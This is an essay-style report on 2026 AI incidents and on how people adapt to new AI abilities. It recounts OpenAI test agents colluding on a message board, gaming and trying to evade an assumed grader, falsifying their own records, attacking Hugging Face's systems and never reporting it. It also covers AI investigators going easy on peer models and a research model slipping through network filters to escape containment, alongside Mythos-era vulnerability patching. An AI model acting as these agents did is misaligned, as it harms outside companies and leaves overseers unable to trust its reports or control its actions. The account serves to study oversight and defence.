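In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a set of hacking exercises to test their abilities. It intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI studying more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent, along with records of about 1,300 agents' actions and reasoning.

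The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the exercises were impossible to solve in the intended way, though they had not planned this. One agent with an impossible exercise set up a shared message board to ask for help. Within a few hours more than 50 others had joined it, and soon hundreds were working on ways to cheat. A few agents acted as managers and assigned work to the rest.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. Many had more than one motive:

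| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn how the test was scored, or get at the scorer | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared computing resources or passwords | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
| To carry out work another agent had assigned | 25 |
| To reset the software in their exercise | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

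The investigators did not check these classifications in detail, but they fit the messages. The agents wanted to pass their test and thought Hugging Face might have something that would help. Some also gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the other agents, who occasionally pressured them to do so.

The agents also all made the same mistake. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed an automatic grader would read the record of their work and fail them for it. OpenAI had not used such a grader, so the agents could have submitted the answers. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to get past it. Having so many agents on the problem helped little because they had all drawn the same wrong conclusion from the same description of the test.

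### What the other agents did

About 500 of the 1,200 agents that communicated did not join the attack, but few of them seem to have refused. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part, so at most about 50 stayed out. Many of the other non-participants had probably stopped running by then or had not yet found the board. The tens of thousands of agents that never found it had no opportunity to object.

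Many of the participating agents knew that the attack went beyond their task. One gave this explanation for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen access.

In the clearest case of one agent restraining another, an agent proposed emailing a real researcher to ask for private data and asked the other agents for consent. One objected that this would be social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that objected had played a leading part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents often used such vetoes to avoid interfering with one another, but hardly ever to protect outsiders.

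None of the agents reported the attack to a person. A search of all the records found only three to six agents that considered alerting anyone. Some thought that reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. A few instead raised their concerns on the message board, which the attackers were also using.

Other AIs did not end the attack either. Most of the agents on the board stopped running at about the same time on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

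### When one AI exposes another

The investigation is the best evidence here that AIs can expose one another. The records were far too long for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol search them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, yet these agents found much of what the public now knows about the incident, including at least 96 cases in which an agent had falsified part of its own record. An AI that takes part in wrongdoing in one setting can evidently help uncover it in another, if people assign it the job and check its work.

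However, GPT-5.6 Sol was not very reliable. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine test, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy of the model to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, partly because other agents on the board had approved it. This is consistent with Goel and colleagues' finding that AI judges are lenient towards models like themselves. Wijk and colleagues noticed no outright lies but could not rule them out.

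A model from another company might have been a stricter investigator, but having different makers is only weak evidence that two models are independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how similarly the models behave and checking whether that similarity predicts the failures that matter. A company choosing a monitor could follow this advice by testing which candidates catch the misconduct that its own model misses.

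### Would rival companies' systems behave differently?

The Hugging Face incident provides little evidence about how rivals would treat one another, because the agents were hardly rivals. About 95% were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar exercises, and one agent's success took nothing away from another. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had also trained them to cooperate with other agents in some situations. Because the agents weren't independent and their interests didn't conflict, it isn't surprising that they failed to restrain one another.

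Agents from rival companies would often have opposing jobs. An agent guarding a system would have a clear reason to raise the alarm if a rival company's agent broke in. But the attackers in July were disobeying their own developer, so a conflict between two companies doesn't guarantee a conflict between their AIs.

The experiments leave out much of what matters in such a case. Multiple-choice tests show whether models make the same mistakes, but not whether one model would report another. The pricing programs were far simpler than today's agents, and their only goal was profit. In an invented story about a threatened AI, a model may be acting out the role the story suggests. Such tests can show that a behaviour is possible, but they don't reliably show how often it will occur in ordinary use.

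The July incident is better evidence on that point, because the agents attacked a real company and nobody had planned it. But it began in an unusual test that had many impossible tasks and some of the usual safeguards against hacking turned off.

A more direct experiment would put agents from several companies in the same realistic setting, give them conflicting jobs, and have some of them misbehave. Researchers could count how many of the others joined in, ignored the misbehavior or reported it. They could also run the test with and without an easy way to contact a person, since some of the July agents that thought of reporting the attack saw no way to do so.

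## How people and institutions have adapted to new AI abilities

People already restrain AI by finding its faults, writing rules for it and repairing what it breaks, whether or not AIs also restrain one another. Some critics therefore object that AI does coevolve with people, so people will already have experience with something like the first very powerful AI when it arrives.

### The case that AI and people coevolve

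The strongest version of the objection is that people and AI adapt to each other before each new model arrives. A company trains a model, and people use it, misuse it and attack it. The company corrects the faults they find and trains the next model with those faults in mind. Other people repair the software that the first model could break into and learn which of its answers to distrust. People are meeting weak AI before strong AI, much as Africa's elephants met clumsy human hunters before skilled ones.

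Developers describe their own work in roughly this way. OpenAI (2025) bases its safety framework on releasing models in stages and continually refining its safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from that summer, when a model built for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use, even though it had gone through the usual tests. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures.

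People also learn much faster than gazelles evolve, and one company's repair can protect millions of users without anyone having to die first.

Developers choose both how fast AI changes and what changes. A lion's cubs are never ten times as fast as their parents, so gazelles never had to cope with such a jump. Nothing similar limits the difference between one AI model and the next. Natural selection also acts on any weakness that gets an animal killed, but developers can correct only the faults they notice, so the faults that remain may be the hardest to see.

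### Claude Mythos and the world's software

Software security is a good test of the objection because public records show how people responded to a new AI ability. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use, for instance to read private files. Developers fix it with a patch, which users then have to install.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find software vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them, mostly without human help. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Decades of human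 attacks had not prepared this software for such a thorough search, much as evolution had not prepared New Zealand's birds for introduced mammals.

Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to defenders first. Its programme, Project Glasswing, began with 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Many had already been using the model for several weeks.

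Epoch AI reported in July that 21 organisations had disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, over 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Dror Poleg's dashboard of 20 large vendors shows 2,363 disclosures in July, compared with 433 a year earlier. Mythos can't be the only cause, because the rise had begun by February. Large vendors usually announce a flaw when they have a patch for it, so many of these disclosures probably came with fixes, and the increase doesn't mean that software became less safe.

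### How many flaws people fixed

Organisations that could fix their own code did so quickly. Mozilla repaired 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026) also reports that companies using a publicly available model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Repairs to open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, were much slower. The table shows what happened to the flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers. The May figures come from Anthropic, the June figures from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and the November figures from Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

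| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported | Flaws fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May (serious flaws only) | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| 7 June | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November | about 5,080 | 217 | 4% |

The share fell partly because Anthropic kept adding new reports, which maintainers had had little time to deal with. But VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that the public record gained only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November, and the new reports don't explain why there were so few.

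The record misses some repairs. Patrick Garrity, the researcher behind VulnCheck's analysis, traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice as many as the record lists as fixed. The record also lists more than 1,600 duplicates, which Anthropic (2026) defines as matches with another of its own findings. Garrity seems to misread them as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first.

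Far more of the flaws were in the partners' own software, and much less is public about those. Todd (2026) reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, but that fewer than half of those who answered Anthropic's survey disclosed how many they had patched. The open-source figures may therefore make the overall response look slower than it was.

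The main obstacle was a shortage of people. In May, serious flaws that Mythos had found took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Some work was also wasted. By early November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had examined 34 of Anthropic's reports, and 19 described no vulnerability. As in the models of evolutionary rescue, defenders struggled when many problems arrived at once, even if they could have handled any one of them.

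Attackers have so far made little use of these flaws. VulnCheck knows of attacks using only 2 of the 442. Todd reports that in the first half of 2026 attackers exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. Slow patching has therefore done less damage than many people feared in April, though this may be because attackers had easier ways in.

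### How long defenders were ahead

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, according to Epoch AI's *Data on cyber vulnerabilities* (2026). The following week, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos in 3 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). No earlier model had completed the attack. Ten attempts each are too few to show which model is better, and the simulated network had no active defences.

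A newer version of Mythos then did better, completing the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation in 3 of 10, according to the institute's report (AISI). But the security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) that, unlike Mythos, GPT-5.5 was available to anyone.

Even in June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. That prediction may be right about most companies, but defenders lose their exclusive access as soon as the first rival catches up. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A rival can therefore catch up without working on hacking specifically.

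Close competition between developers makes it less likely that one AI will have no peers, but it also shortens the time defenders have to prepare for each new ability.

People who find a software vulnerability usually tell the developer privately and wait 90 days before publishing it. From January 2027, Anthropic will wait only 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. Its reason, quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), is that the old policies "assumed that fixes moved at human speed" and that two people would rarely find the same flaw. If attackers will soon find a flaw with their own models anyway, keeping it secret mostly prevents users from protecting themselves. But if volunteers can't write a patch in 30 days, attackers can use the published details to exploit the flaw before it is fixed.

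### When a head start is enough

A defensive head start means giving defenders a new ability before attackers can get it. It works fully only if defenders have enough time to find a weakness, prepare a fix and install it everywhere. Mozilla could do much of this in weeks. For many other organisations, installing patches is the slow part. Moody's, the credit-rating company, found in October 2026 that even vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch.

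Defenders can also use the time to protect themselves against flaws that nobody has found yet. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic searched 25 open-source projects for code that strangers could reach unnecessarily. One was OpenSSH, which people use to log in to distant computers. Its developers responded with a version in which someone who has not logged in can no longer reach about 20% of the code. Any undiscovered flaws in that code are now much harder to attack, however good the next model is at finding them.

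A head start helps defenders much less when the defence involves physical equipment. A software company can copy a patch millions of times for almost nothing, but a power station may have to shut down equipment to install it. In June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare. However, it makes an exception to its new deadlines for critical infrastructure because repairs there take longer. In April, it had warned that securing the world's infrastructure might take years, while AI would advance substantially within months.

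Defence against disease is slower still. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020. Trials and production then took most of the year, and only about half the world's people were fully vaccinated by the end of 2021. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved at most a few days.

Adaptation has a further limit if the danger is the AI itself. In Glasswing, defenders had the most capable model and used it to prepare for later attackers with similar models. If the most capable model were the attacker, defenders would have to rely on weaker models or on copies of the attacker. The model's developers would also be the first to face it, so it matters a great deal whether they notice trouble and stop.

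### When developers have slowed down

OpenAI slowed its own work several times in 2026:

| When | What OpenAI did | What prompted it | Did harm outside OpenAI come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By July | Paused access to a model built for long tasks | New kinds of failure in internal use | None reported |
| August | Announced a two-week pause in some training and put its largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face attack, and early signs that an upcoming model might have critical hacking ability | Yes |
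| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and testing of its most capable models | A model in training had reached the internet | None reported from that model |
| September | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | No |
| By November | Required a safety review before each stage of a model's development and use | Mainly the Hugging Face attack | Yes |

The August pause was partly a precaution. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes it to both the attack on Hugging Face and evidence about Astra, which had not yet done any known harm. GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of stopping before harm, because OpenAI cancelled its planned October release after testing whether it behaved as intended. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

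OpenAI paused training in September after a containment failure. The company had meant to keep a research model offline, but the model found a gap in the network's filters and used it to ask an outside chatbot about a research question. An alarm went off within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

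ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now trains its leading models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

These events are good evidence for the coevolution objection. In July, OpenAI's monitoring didn't cover every run in which models used tools. By September the monitoring worked but the shutdown didn't, and by November OpenAI had a better shutdown. When OpenAI replayed the July records through its new system, it found that the system would have raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face (Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). This was a fairly easy test, since OpenAI had strengthened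 the system in response to that attack.

OpenAI could correct each of these failures because it was still in control afterwards. People can't learn this way from a failure that leaves them unable to correct anything, so they need warnings beforehand from tests and monitoring, as with GPT-6.1 Astra. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

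OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers write structured safety documents before they continue any major run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). OpenAI aspires to make these documents safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that the aviation and nuclear industries use.

Unlike the limits that foxes place on stoats, OpenAI's pauses were voluntary and lasted only as long as the company chose. Such precautions are also expensive. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. In The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom says that the effort looks genuine but that how long it lasts will depend partly on market pressure. A joint slowdown would ease that pressure, since no company would lose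 ground to the others, but it might be illegal. TechSpot reports that public calls for slower development by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI helped to prompt an antitrust lawsuit.

### How fast societies adapt

Researchers were writing about adaptation well before Mythos. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue that controlling who has a dangerous ability gets harder as more developers can produce it. Besides controlling access, they want societies to prepare by making harmful uses less likely, defending against them and repairing the damage.

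Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote in 2025 about "adaptation buffers", the periods between an ability's first appearance in a leading model and its spread to models that almost anyone can use. Toner wants governments to use this time to build defences. For Mythos, the public part of the buffer lasted 16 days if it ended with GPT-5.5. It would be longer if it ends with the first comparable open-weight model, since open-weight models trailed the leaders by about four months on average in early 2026.

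Some responses fit easily into a buffer of four months, and others don't:

| Response | Time taken |
|---|---|
| A person acknowledges an alarm at OpenAI | 3 minutes |
| Maintainers patch a serious flaw found by Mythos | 2 weeks on average |
| Organisations patch a vulnerability under attack | Typically 3 months |
| Anthropic's shorter deadlines take effect | 9 months after it announced Mythos |
| The EU's AI Act comes into force | Over 3 years after the first proposal |

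The slower responses need more people to agree or act. AI can help write a software patch faster, but it can do less to speed up a parliament's timetable or a hospital's maintenance schedule.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a new ability changes the world only as people and organisations change how they work, which usually takes decades. Factories, for example, needed about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because their owners had to redesign them around it. Narayanan and Kapoor find this slowness partly reassuring, because if AI spreads in the same way, people will have time to adapt their laws and habits.

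That is a good reason to expect slow change wherever using AI depends on people's cooperation, as it does in most workplaces. But attackers don't need that cooperation. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI may also take years to replace its old software, and in the meantime attackers can use AI to break into its systems.

Slow institutions also won't hold back AI research if AI does the research itself. OpenAI has warned that without enough safeguards, self-improving AI could advance faster than people can understand or supervise it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. It says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and that developers should not pursue it until they can do so safely. If they pursued it sooner, a new generation of AI could arrive before people had corrected the previous one.
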